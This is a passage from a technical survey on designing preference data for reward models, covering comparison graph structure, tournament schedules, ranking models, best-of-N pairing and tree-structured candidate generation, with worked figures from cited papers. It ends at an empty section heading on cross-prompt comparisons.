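With a fixed number of labels, the differences between graphs grow with the number of responses, $N$. The average resistance in a star is $2-2/N$ times that in a round robin, so it is always less than twice as high. In a chain, the factor is $(N+1)/3$. With 100 responses, the factor is about 34 for a chain and 17 for a ring.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove general limits of this kind. They consider the worst case over all rewards within a bounded range. For $N$ responses and $n$ labels, the expected total squared error satisfies

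$$c_1\,\frac{N^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{worst-case error} \;\le\; c_2\,\frac{N}{\bar\lambda_2\, n},$$

where $\bar\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue after dividing the Laplacian by $n$. The lower limit applies to every estimation method and every graph, and the upper limit to maximum likelihood. The constants depend on the range of the rewards, and the worst-case error has no finite limit if that range is unbounded.

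The two limits match, up to constants, when $\bar\lambda_2$ is of order $1/N$, as it is for round robins, stars and expanders (graphs with few lines per response but no bottleneck). For chains, rings and two round robins joined by one pair, the error lies between orders $N^3/n$ and $N^4/n$. If the number of responses doubles, keeping the average error per response the same takes about twice as many labels on a round robin, star or expander, and at least four times as many on a chain. In the paper's simulations, the star and the round robin had the lowest errors even when the true rewards were chosen to be difficult for those two graphs.

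Expanders are the practical choice for large pools. A round robin of 100 responses needs 4,950 labels to cover every pair once, whereas a graph with four lines per response needs 200. Han and colleagues show why so few lines can be enough. In a well-connected graph with at most one label per pair, the resistance between two responses is close to $1/d_i + 1/d_j$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their numbers of labels, so the rest of the graph hardly affects it.

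Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that guarantees based on eigenvalues can greatly overstate the error. They give every compared pair the same large number of labels and prove that the relative error grows with the square root of the resistance. For two round robins joined by a long chain, an earlier eigenvalue guarantee grew as $N^{3.5}$, while theirs grows as $\sqrt N$. Their results don't compare graphs with the same total number of labels, though, since a graph with more compared pairs gets more labels.

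Preference data for language models usually have only a few responses per prompt, so the shape matters much less. With four responses and a separate reward for each, the average variance is 1.1 times that of a round robin for a ring, 1.5 times for a star and 1.7 times for a chain. A developer could make up for any of these with less than twice as many labels, but if the comparisons don't connect all the responses, no number of labels on the same pairs is enough.

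The good results for the star also depend heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula. Two responses in a star that both beat the centre can be ranked only by how often they beat it. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) considers models with weaker assumptions, including one in which the better item always has the same chance of winning, so the win rate doesn't show how much better it is. Under these models, even unlimited labels on a connected graph don't guarantee the right answer if a large share of the items are never compared with each other, as in a star. A round robin is safer in this respect because it compares every pair directly.

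### Tournament schedules

Sports organisers have also long had to choose which pairs to compare, and their schedules are comparison graphs. A round robin estimates all margins with equal precision. When it would take too many matches, a simple substitute is a cyclic design, in which competitors are arranged in a circle and each plays those a fixed number of places away, called the step. The ring is a cyclic design with only a step of one. For eight responses, adding a step of four, which pairs opposite responses, reduced the average resistance from 0.43 to 0.29 with the same number of labels, because it created shortcuts across the circle.

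A knockout needs only $N-1$ matches in about $\log_2 N$ rounds, so eight responses take seven matches in three rounds. With four labels per match, the average resistance is 0.61 and the worst is 1.25, between two responses that are five matches apart. The winner and runner-up have met directly, so the resistance between them is 0.25.

A knockout is mainly a way to find a good response, and with one label per match it is not very reliable even for that. If the best response has a reward 1 higher than every other, it wins each match 73% of the time but wins all three only 39% of the time. Deciding each match by the majority of three labels raises this to 56%. A single-label knockout also can't produce finite reward estimates, because the winner never loses a match. The lack of estimates matters less to a developer who only needs a strong response for a pair, as in best-of-N pairing.

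A Swiss tournament eliminates nobody and pairs competitors with similar scores in each round. For eight responses, three rounds give 12 pairs. Suppose the first two rounds stay within separate halves of the draw and the third pairs responses from different halves. Depending on the results, the graph is then either a cube, with the responses at its corners, or the ring with opposite responses also compared. With 28 labels, either graph has an average resistance of at most 0.30 and a worst resistance of at most 0.36, nearly as good as the round robin. The resistance is this low because the early rounds pair responses before anyone knows which are similar. As the rounds continue, more of the pairs are neighbours in the ranking, and the graph becomes more like a chain.

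Pairing neighbours has an advantage that the resistances above leave out, which is that close comparisons carry more information. So far all the responses have been almost equally good. Suppose instead that their rewards are 1 apart, so the best leads the worst by 7. The table gives the variance of the estimated margin for three ways of spending 28 labels evenly, now weighting each label by $p(1-p)$:

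| Pairs compared | Nearly equal rewards, average | Rewards 1 apart, average | Rewards 1 apart, best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Responses within two places in the ranking | 1.6 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Neighbours in the ranking only | 3.0 | 3.8 | 8.9 |

When rewards are widely spread, the round robin wastes many labels on pairs whose outcome is nearly certain, and comparing only immediate neighbours makes the paths too long. Comparing each response with those up to two places away is better than either. Chen's results suggest how wide this range should be in larger pools. If annotators compare each of $N$ items only with those within $r$ places, the error in the estimated margin between distant items includes a factor of about $\sqrt{N/r^2+1}$. Once $r$ reaches $\sqrt N$, or ten places for 100 items, margins between distant items are nearly as easy to estimate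 as those between close ones.

A developer can't choose pairs by rank before having a ranking, so Swiss tournaments build one as they go. The calculations here assume the final graph was fixed in advance, which isn't strictly true of Swiss or knockout schedules, because their pairs depend on earlier results. The calculations also count every margin equally, though the intended policy depends on some margins more than others.

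### Inferring labels from a sequence

A connected schedule also lets a developer infer labels that nobody gave. If A beat B and B beat C, the developer might add a label for A over C. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in robot training, where people compare short recordings of behaviour, called trajectories. The usual method takes two new trajectories for each label, which produces isolated pairs. In the paper's sequential method, the annotator compares each new trajectory with the previous one, so the graph is a chain. In its root method, the annotator compares each new trajectory with the best so far.

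Feedback efficiency is the number of labelled pairs, including inferred ones, per human label. It is 1 for isolated pairs. For trajectories in random order, the average approaches $1/(e-2)$, or about 1.392, for the sequential method and 2 for the root method. These averages correspond to the reported gains of 39.2% and 100% over isolated pairs. In the worst possible order, neither method can infer any labels, so the efficiency is 1.

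The figures count labels, not how much information they provide. The derivation also assumes that preferences are strictly transitive, that there are no ties, and that the annotator always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. Real labels are noisy, but under Bradley–Terry this harms the sequential method less than one might expect. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. The labels for these two pairs both match this order 53% of the time and both reverse it 7% of the time. Otherwise, they imply no order between A and C. So 88% of the inferred labels favour A over C, exactly the rate at which A would win a direct comparison.

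But an inferred label adds no new evidence, because it follows entirely from the two labels behind it. It therefore does not lower the resistance between A and C, and counting it as a separate label makes the fitted estimates look more precise than they are. Hwang and colleagues allow for this dependence in their error bounds, which after $T$ iterations are of order $\ln T/\sqrt T$ for the sequential method and $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ for the root method.

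Compared with isolated pairs, the root method improved the robots' average reward by 29.0% in simulated movement tasks and their average success rate by 25.0% in simulated object-handling tasks. It also outperformed the sequential method. The inferred labels may account for some of this, but removing them made little difference in the earlier experiment with the IMPEC method, which is a reason to doubt that they were the main cause. The methods also produce differently shaped graphs. Among 100 trajectories in random order, the best so far changes only about four times, so the root method produces about five stars joined in a row. A path of about six comparisons is usually enough to connect any two trajectories, compared with an average of 34 in a chain.

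### From graphs to reward models

The resistance calculations assume a separate reward for each response, so they don't carry over to a reward model with shared features. The connectivity degree of Pukdee and colleagues, which showed earlier whether the compared pairs settle the test margins at all, also extends $\lambda_2$ to these models. To write it in symbols, let $\tilde P$ be the comparison distribution (how often each pair is compared, whichever response wins), $Q$ the distribution of test responses, and $\mathcal H$ the set of reward functions the model can represent. Then

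$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H} \frac{\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q(f-g)},$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the margin under $f$, and the variance is taken over responses to the same prompt and averaged over prompts.

When the reward model is a table with one reward for each of $N$ responses, all equally likely at test time, the connectivity degree is $N\bar\lambda_2$. In the example with eight responses, it is 2.29 for the round robin, 1.14 for the star, 0.59 for the ring, 0.17 for the chain and 0 for isolated pairs. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the feature differences, after rescaling the features to have unit variance and no correlation at test time. With two such features and a correlation of $\rho$ between their differences in randomly drawn training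 pairs, it is $2(1-\rho)$. Like a bottleneck in the graph, correlation between the features therefore lowers the connectivity degree, which falls from 2 at $\rho = 0$ to 0.2 at $\rho = 0.9$.

Pukdee and colleagues use the connectivity degree to bound accuracy, the share of test pairs that the learned reward $\hat r$ puts in the right order. If $r^*$ is the true reward and the model can represent it, then with high probability

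$$\mathrm{Acc}(\hat r) \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\left[\,P\big(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k\big) - \frac{D\cdot C}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\right].$$

$D$ is a constant, and $C$ is a complexity term that grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with the number of labels. An error in a margin can reverse the order of two responses only if it is larger than the margin, so for any threshold $k$, the learned reward gets a pair right if the true margin is at least $k$ and the error is smaller than $k$. The first term is the share of pairs with a true margin of at least $k$, and the second limits the share with an error of at least $k$.

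The bound is loose. If 80% of test pairs have margins of at least 1 and the second term is 0.25 at that threshold, the bound guarantees 55% accuracy. Halving the connectivity degree doubles the second term and lowers the guarantee to 30%, which is useless because guessing achieves 50%. The complexity term also grows steeply with the range of rewards the model allows, because one of its factors is the reciprocal of $p(1-p)$ at the largest possible margin. That factor is about 10 if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and about 22,000 if they lie between −5 and 5.

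To test whether margin and connectivity matter in practice, they ran experiments with 16 items that served as both prompts and responses. Each item was a random list of 128 numbers. A two-layer neural network turned each item into a list of eight numbers, and the true reward was the cosine similarity between the prompt's list and the response's list, which lies between −1 and 1. They trained another network of the same design on comparisons and averaged the results over five runs.

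They first changed the margins by replacing the true reward with one that ranked the responses in the same order but spaced them evenly, so that no two were very close. This improved accuracy considerably when there were few labels, especially on the pairs that had been closest, but the advantage shrank as labels were added. Developers can't simply choose an evenly spaced reward, because the intended policy depends on the spacing as well as the order.

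Next they kept the reward fixed and changed which responses appeared as losers, drawing them with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*}$. Negative values of $\alpha$ make poor responses (easy negatives) more likely, and positive values favor good ones (hard negatives). They varied $\alpha$ from −16 to 16 and adjusted the distribution of winners to match. Connectivity and accuracy were both low at the two extremes. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, as expected, because the connectivity degree describes the two reward functions that are hardest to tell apart, and the true reward may not be one of them.

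At an extreme setting such as $\alpha=16$, though, a response with a reward of 1 is about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with a reward of 0.5. Many responses hardly ever appear, so the low accuracy is close to that of a disconnected graph. It is weaker evidence about the moderate differences between pairing rules that a developer would consider.

Finally, they searched for the distribution of losers that maximised connectivity and compared it with drawing losers uniformly. They multiplied the true reward by different factors to vary the margins. The search raised connectivity every time, but accuracy improved only when the margins were large. When they were small, the labels were too close to random for a better choice of pairs to help.

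These results fit the theory, but they come from a setting with only 256 combinations of prompt and response, where the model could represent the true reward exactly. A reward model used to train a language model starts from features learned on a vast amount of text, and it may be unable to represent the true reward. Connectivity is also harder to measure for a large network. Pukdee and colleagues used gradient descent to search for the worst pair of reward functions, and if the search misses that pair, the measured connectivity degree is too high. They also point out that they needed to know the true reward to design their distributions, whereas a developer collects comparisons to learn it.

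## How many candidates should each prompt get, and which should be paired?

A developer also decides how many responses to generate for each prompt. With a budget for reading 48,000 responses, the developer could use 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three, or 12,000 with four. Reading responses usually costs more than generating them. During data collection for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, each comparison took an annotator between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

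There are statistical arguments for both options. Suppose the developer wants to estimate an average over prompts, such as how strongly people prefer short answers. With $T$ responses in total and $M$ per prompt, the variance of such an average is

$$\frac{M\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}{T},$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much prompts differ from one another and $V_{\text{within}}$ how much responses to the same prompt differ. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this formula for a method of comparing language models, but the same arithmetic applies to other averages over prompts. The variance is smallest when $M$ is as small as possible. Since a comparison needs two responses, this favours two per prompt, provided that new prompts cost nothing.

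Because of the per-prompt offset, $K$ responses to the same prompt give only $K-1$ independent margins, so a fixed total of responses yields more margins when each prompt gets more of them. The 48,000 responses give 24,000 independent margins with two responses per prompt, 32,000 with three and 36,000 with four.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, tested these three splits on two small models. One training method, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), uses the whole ranking of a prompt's responses. The other, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains only on the top response. The numbers are average scores from a separate reward model:

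| Prompts × responses | OPT-1.3B, PRO | OPT-1.3B, SFT | LLaMA-7B, PRO | LLaMA-7B, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 × 2 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 16,000 × 3 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| 12,000 × 4 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 56.1 |

Four responses per prompt did best in every column. But SFT, which uses only the top-ranked response, gained about as much as PRO, so much of the benefit may come from the best of four responses being better than the best of two. The rankings also came from a reward model instead of people. The budget was measured in responses, although ranking four responses takes more than twice as many comparisons as ranking two.

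*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) instead fixed the number of comparisons, using simulated annotators to build test sets for reward models. More responses per prompt made a reward model's test accuracy a better predictor of how well it would pick the best of several responses. When the total number of comparisons was small, this benefit quickly faded as the number of responses grew. When the reward model was used for reinforcement learning, extra responses made little difference.

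### What a full ranking contributes

The standard model of rankings, Plackett–Luce, extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses. It assumes that the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. If $y_1$ is the response ranked first and $y_K$ the one ranked last, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K} e^{r(x,y_k)}}.$$

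For responses A, B and C with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the annotator picks C first with probability 0.67 and then prefers B to A with probability 0.73. The correct ranking therefore has probability 0.49.

This ranking contains three pairs, C over B, B over A and C over A, and a developer could train on them as if they were three separate labels. Three independent labels would form a cycle 13% of the time, whereas a ranking never does, because the first two pairs already imply the third. In general, a ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs but much less information than that many independent labels. If the responses are equally good, it is worth $2(K - H_K)$ labels, where $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. The last three columns of the table give the variance of an estimated margin, multiplied by the number of rankings collected:

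| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth in independent labels | Variance, ranking formula | Variance, separate pairs | Variance if the pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 28 | 10.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Splitting the ranking into pairs loses little precision. Under Plackett–Luce, each pair taken alone follows Bradley–Terry with the same rewards, so fitting the pairs and fitting the full ranking both converge to the correct rewards. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves this for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and shows that fitting the full ranking is more precise given enough data. For four equally good responses, the variance differs by about 6%. Treating the pairs as independent when calculating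 the uncertainty is a more serious mistake. With eight responses, the true variance is three times the calculated variance.

Ranking mainly reduces how much annotators read. An annotator who sorts four responses by comparing two at a time may need five comparisons, which is more than the 3.8 independent labels the ranking is worth. But the annotator reads only four responses, instead of the eight in four separate pairs. This saving is limited because people struggle to keep many long texts in mind at once. *Principled Reinforcement Learning* cites a recommendation to rank no more than seven options.

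The ranking formula also assumes a particular way of ranking. Someone who starts by discarding the worst response would produce rankings with different probabilities, even with the same rewards. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which uses rankings to train robots, objects that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards their joint structure. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that splitting rankings for DPO discards transitivity. But the pairs from a complete ranking contain every transitive implication, so splitting changes how much weight each one gets in training.

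GraphDPO contrasts each response with all the responses ranked strictly below it. Its loss equals the Plackett–Luce loss up to a constant factor when the ranking has no ties, but the two differ when responses tie. If two of four programs pass their tests and two fail, GraphDPO contrasts each passing program with both failing ones and makes no comparison within either group, whereas a strict ranking would require an arbitrary order within each group. GraphDPO outperformed ordinary DPO and ranking methods on mathematics and programming tasks.

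### Pairing the best of N candidates

Many developers use several candidates to make a single pair. In best-of-N pairing, they draw $N$ responses from a base distribution, usually the model's own policy, and use the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the rest. With $N=2$, this is an ordinary comparison.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what reward a model learns from such pairs. They assume that the judge always picks the candidate with the highest true reward. Every pair then agrees with the true order, so the best-fitting margins are infinite unless the reward model limits them, as with the unanimous labels discussed earlier. To get a finite answer, they first study a simpler version in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the base distribution. This draw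 is sometimes better than the chosen response but is still labeled as rejected, and the resulting contradictions keep the margins finite.

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a draw from the base distribution has a reward no higher than that of $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that its reward is strictly lower. If no two responses have the same reward, $y$ is the best of $N$ draws when all of them are no better than $y$ but not all are worse:

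$$P_{\text{best}}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

With unlimited data, the learned reward is, up to a per-prompt offset,

$$r_N(y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

If the rejected response is the worst of $N$ fresh draws, the denominator changes from $P_{\text{base}}$ to the probability that a response is the worst of the $N$. Both learned rewards rank the responses in the true order.

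If four responses are equally likely and $N=2$, the best response is chosen with probability $1 - (3/4)^2 = 0.44$ and the second best with probability $(3/4)^2 - (2/4)^2 = 0.31$. The learned gap between them is $\log(0.4375/0.3125) = 0.34$. With $N=4$, the probabilities are 0.68 and 0.25, and the gap grows to 0.99 even though the true rewards are the same.

The true rewards enter the formula only through their order. If they are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the intended policy with a uniform reference and $\beta=1$ gives the best response 64% of the time. If they are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, it does so 25% of the time. Best-of-N data would be identical in the two cases, and the trained policy would give the best response 44% of the time with $N=2$, 68% with $N=4$ and 90% with $N=8$. These are the probabilities that the best response appears among $N$ draws. The match follows from substituting $r_N$ into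 the closed form for the policy, because the two copies of $P_{\text{base}}$ cancel when the base distribution is also the reference policy and $\beta=1$.

Rewards learned from such data therefore have the right order, but their scale depends on $N$ and the base distribution, as does the policy at a given $\beta$. When $N$ is large, doubling it changes the policy about as much as halving $\beta$, so a developer who changes $N$ should retune $\beta$.

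The pairs developers use, best against random and best against worst from the same set, have no such closed form. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the reward model's outputs are bounded, the rewards learned from these pairs approach those learned from the simpler versions as $N$ grows. The bound on the mean squared difference in margins shrinks in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ for best against random, and exponentially for best against worst.

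The loss of scale comes from assuming that the judge never errs. If people instead pick the best candidate with Plackett–Luce probabilities, then in any set containing both A and B, the odds of picking A over B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$, whatever the other candidates are. Choosing the rejected response at random from the rest leaves these odds unchanged, so best-against-random pairs would give the true margins for every $N$. Best-against-worst pairs would still exaggerate them. With three candidates whose rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, the data would imply a margin of 1.5 between the highest and lowest instead of 1. The scale is therefore lost most completely when a reward model picks the responses, but then the developer already has its scores and can use them directly.

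### Larger margins and narrower comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues show that the learned margins grow linearly with $N$:

$$r_N(y)-r_N(y') = N\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + \text{a bounded term}.$$

As $N$ grows, larger margins make the order easier to learn, but the comparisons become less varied. When the rejected response is a fresh draw, the comparison graph approaches a star with the best response at its centre. When it is the worst of $N$, the graph approaches a single edge between the best and worst responses.

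For the four equally likely responses, the table gives the learned gap between the top two and the connectivity degree, scaled so that comparing all six pairs equally often gives 1:

| N | Gap, fresh draw rejected | Gap, worst of N rejected | Connectivity, fresh draw | Connectivity, worst of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 3.70 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 2.24 | 7.78 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
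| 16 | 4.59 | 15.68 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

In this example, connectivity shrinks exponentially with $N$ when the rejected response is the worst of $N$, because the two middle responses drop out of the comparisons. When the rejected response is a fresh draw, connectivity levels off at 0.50, because the comparisons still form a star, which is connected. Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity as shrinking exponentially with $N$. This is true of their lower bound, but their upper bound for a fresh draw includes a term that doesn't depend on $N$.

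The accuracy guarantee for a fresh draw combines the two effects in an error term proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda_{\text{conn}})$, where $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is the connectivity degree. The same reasoning applies to a worst-of-N rejected response, for which $N^2\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ rises from 3.6 at $N=2$ to 10 at $N=8$, then falls to 3.9 at $N=16$, so the guarantee is strongest at a moderate $N$. With a fresh draw, $N^2\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ keeps rising with $N$, so any penalty for a large $N$ has to come from the guarantee's complexity term, which grows with the range of rewards.

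### What it costs to find the best candidate

In experiments, the best $N$ depended on the number of training pairs. Pukdee and colleagues first reused their earlier paper's artificial setting with 16 items, using a fresh draw as the rejected response in each pair and averaging over 20 runs. With few pairs, a larger $N$ gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onwards, $N=2$ matched or beat every larger value, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of $N=8$.

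Pukdee and colleagues then used prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the true reward. They trained a linear layer on top of a frozen copy of Llama. With $N=16$, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. The smaller $N$ needed four times as many pairs but only half as many generated responses, 16,384 instead of 32,768. A larger $N$ was never worse than a smaller one here, even with many pairs. They suggest that connectivity may have mattered less because the test pairs didn't cover all responses evenly. Pairing the best response with the worst beat pairing it with a random one when there were few pairs, and the two methods performed similarly when there were many.

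They conclude that developers should use a larger $N$ when preference labels are scarce. They count each finished pair as one label, however much work went into finding the best candidate. They justify this count partly by saying that a knockout tournament finds the best of $N$ candidates with at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. The tournament takes $N-1$ comparisons, or 15 for 16 candidates.

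When finding the best of $N$ responses takes $N-1$ comparisons, the UltraFeedback result favours $N=2$. The 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ would take 15 comparisons each, or 30,720 in total, which is nearly four times the 8,192 needed to reach the same accuracy with $N=2$. Finding the worst response as well raises the number for each prompt from 15 to 22. A knockout's 15 labels also connect all 16 responses, so a developer who keeps only one pair discards most of that information.

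A large $N$ still makes sense when finding the best candidate takes little more effort than a single comparison. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of choosing among images, which people can take in at a glance. A large $N$ also makes sense when a reward model scores the responses, because it needs to score each one only once. Neither condition holds when people judge long written answers.

### Shaping the base distribution

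The margin formula also gives a reason to change which candidates the developer generates. Pukdee and colleagues define the between mass of two responses as the share of the base distribution whose reward lies between theirs. They recommend increasing this share for the comparisons that matter most. For safety, this means generating many mediocre responses whose rewards fall between those of the harmful and the acceptable ones.

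Between mass is only a rough guide, because the formula depends on the ratio of $F(y)$ to $F(y')$, not their difference. Among the four equally likely responses, neighbours in the ranking all differ by 0.25 in $F$, yet each extra candidate eventually adds about 0.69 to the learned gap between the bottom two and only about 0.29 to the gap between the top two.

One experiment tested the recommendation by changing how often candidates came from a given 30-percentile band of reward scores. A fifth of the generated responses were accepted automatically. The rest were kept only if their scores fell inside the band, to make such candidates more common, or only if they fell outside it, to make them rarer. The candidates were then used to make 512 best-against-random pairs with $N=4$, and the results were averaged over 10 runs.

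On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses helped most and adding high-scoring ones did substantial harm, as predicted. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy rose when Pukdee and colleagues removed responses from the middle of the score range and fell when they added more from the top. They attribute this to the model's answers already being strong, with scores concentrated around 25. In the test pairs, correct answers also averaged about 25 and incorrect ones about 15, so adding even stronger candidates would put few responses between those two scores. On general instructions from UltraFeedback, removing some responses from the middle and upper range helped, and adding more there hurt. Pukdee and colleagues take this as a reason to spread candidates more evenly, but they describe the evidence from the score distributions as weaker.

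The safety result supports between mass most clearly. In the other two cases, the explanation depends on where the original scores lay, so a developer would have to measure those scores before deciding which candidates to add.

### Which response to reject

Sampling more candidates improves the chosen response, but with diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 candidates is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above, and the best of 200 is 2.7 above. The worst candidate becomes more extreme at the same rate, which can harm training.

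Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, trained four models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with DPO, using a reward model to pick the best and worst of up to 200 responses per prompt. Adding candidates did not steadily improve the models and often made them worse. The decline was clearest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, was 42.0% with 400 candidates, while an earlier paper had reported 48.2% with five.

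To find out which end of the range was responsible, they picked seven responses per prompt: the best, the worst, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained each model separately on each of the 21 pairings. The best results usually came from choosing the response two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting the one two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairs with scores too close together did badly, and rejecting the response one standard deviation above the mean instead of two below reduced the win rate to 34.6%.

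Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may be so obviously bad that learning to avoid it teaches the model little about ordinary responses. This fits the narrowing of the comparison graph, although Xiao and colleagues tested trained policies and Pukdee and colleagues tested reward models.

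Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the best of all the candidates, as the chosen response, with the worst of a random five, as the rejected one. With this rule, results for all four models improved as the number of candidates grew from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. That model's win rate was 49.1% at 400 candidates. Xiao and colleagues use the worst of five to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below, so the rule's success suggests that the rejected response's exact score matters less than avoiding the extreme low end.

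*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also finds that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the choice of rejected response often matters less. It cites an earlier comparison in which pairing the best response with a random one and pairing it with the worst one performed similarly on several tasks.

Developers often use few candidates. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work showing that five per prompt are enough for large gains. The developers of LLM-jp-4 generated four and paired the ones that a judge model scored highest and lowest (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). They discarded a pair if one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to prevent the model from learning to prefer a particular length. *BEACON* (2025) instead uses a stopping rule to decide how many candidates each prompt needs, and tests it against a fixed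 16.

### Candidates that share an opening

All the methods so far generate each response to a prompt separately. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, generate them as a tree instead. The model writes a full response, which the developer cuts into segments. The model then returns to the end of an earlier segment and writes a different continuation. Repeating this produces a tree in which every path from the prompt to a final segment is a complete response, and many responses share an opening. Annotators compare randomly chosen pairs of complete responses and can skip any opening the two share.

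Qiu and colleagues analyse this with a graph whose edges represent either labels or similarities between responses that the model learned in pretraining. Uncertainty about the margin between two responses accumulates along the path that connects them, much like electrical resistance. Their main result is that, for $n$ labels, the tree reduces this uncertainty by a factor of up to order $\log n/\log\log n$ compared with independent responses.

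The result depends on strong assumptions. Labels must give a noisy estimate of the margin's size, not just the winner, and the reward model must make nearly the best possible inferences from the graph. The advantage also appears only for highly diverse tasks with limited data. A task counts as highly diverse if dividing its responses into $M$ groups reduces the uncertainty within each group only as $M^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The advantage is then a factor of $(\log n)^{1-\alpha}/\log\log n$. Ignoring constants, for 20,000 labels this is at most 4.3, and only 1.4 when $\alpha = 0.5$. With enough data to make uncertainty between similar responses negligible, independent responses have the better bound for these tasks. For less diverse tasks, the two bounds are the same. These are all upper bounds, so a smaller one doesn't prove that the actual error is smaller.

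They tested the tree on conversation, mathematics and dialogue summarisation, with about 20,000 labelled pairs per task for each method. After reinforcement learning, responses from the models trained with tree data won 74%, 63% and 58% of comparisons against those from the models trained with independent responses, an average of 65%. The average length an annotator would need to read also fell from 301 to 237, though it barely fell for summaries. GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the tree-trained models as often.

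Shared openings may help for the same reason as pairs that differ in only one trait. If two solutions to a mathematics problem are identical up to the third step, the label can depend only on what follows. With independent solutions, the label might reflect the method, the layout or the final answer. A second experiment is consistent with tree data teaching finer distinctions. Qiu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of $N$ responses for further training, with $N$ from 4 to 512. As $N$ grew, the policies trained with the tree-trained reward model kept improving, while those trained with the other reward model improved little.

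## Does it help to compare responses to different prompts?

The pairing rules described so far all match responses to the same prompt. In a cross-prompt comparison, an annotator reads two prompts, each with one response, and decides which response answers its own prompt better. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna et al., 2024) gives an example. One user says that a dog keeps scratching but has no fleas, and the response suggests that the cause is dry skin and recommends a bath. Another user asks for chili recipes, and the model apologises for having no experience of cooking. Annotators had rejected each response in favour of another answer to the same prompt. When they compared the two rejected responses, they preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

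If the Bradley–Terry model also holds between prompts, the probability that response $y_1$ to prompt $x_1$ beats response $y_2$ to prompt $x_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big).$$

When the two responses answer different prompts, the per-prompt offsets no longer cancel. Adding 2 to every reward for the first prompt raises the margin of its response over the other by 2, so cross-prompt labels can be used to estimate how the two prompts' offsets differ. In the comparison graph, a cross-prompt label adds a line between the two prompts' clusters.

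### What a link between prompts can add

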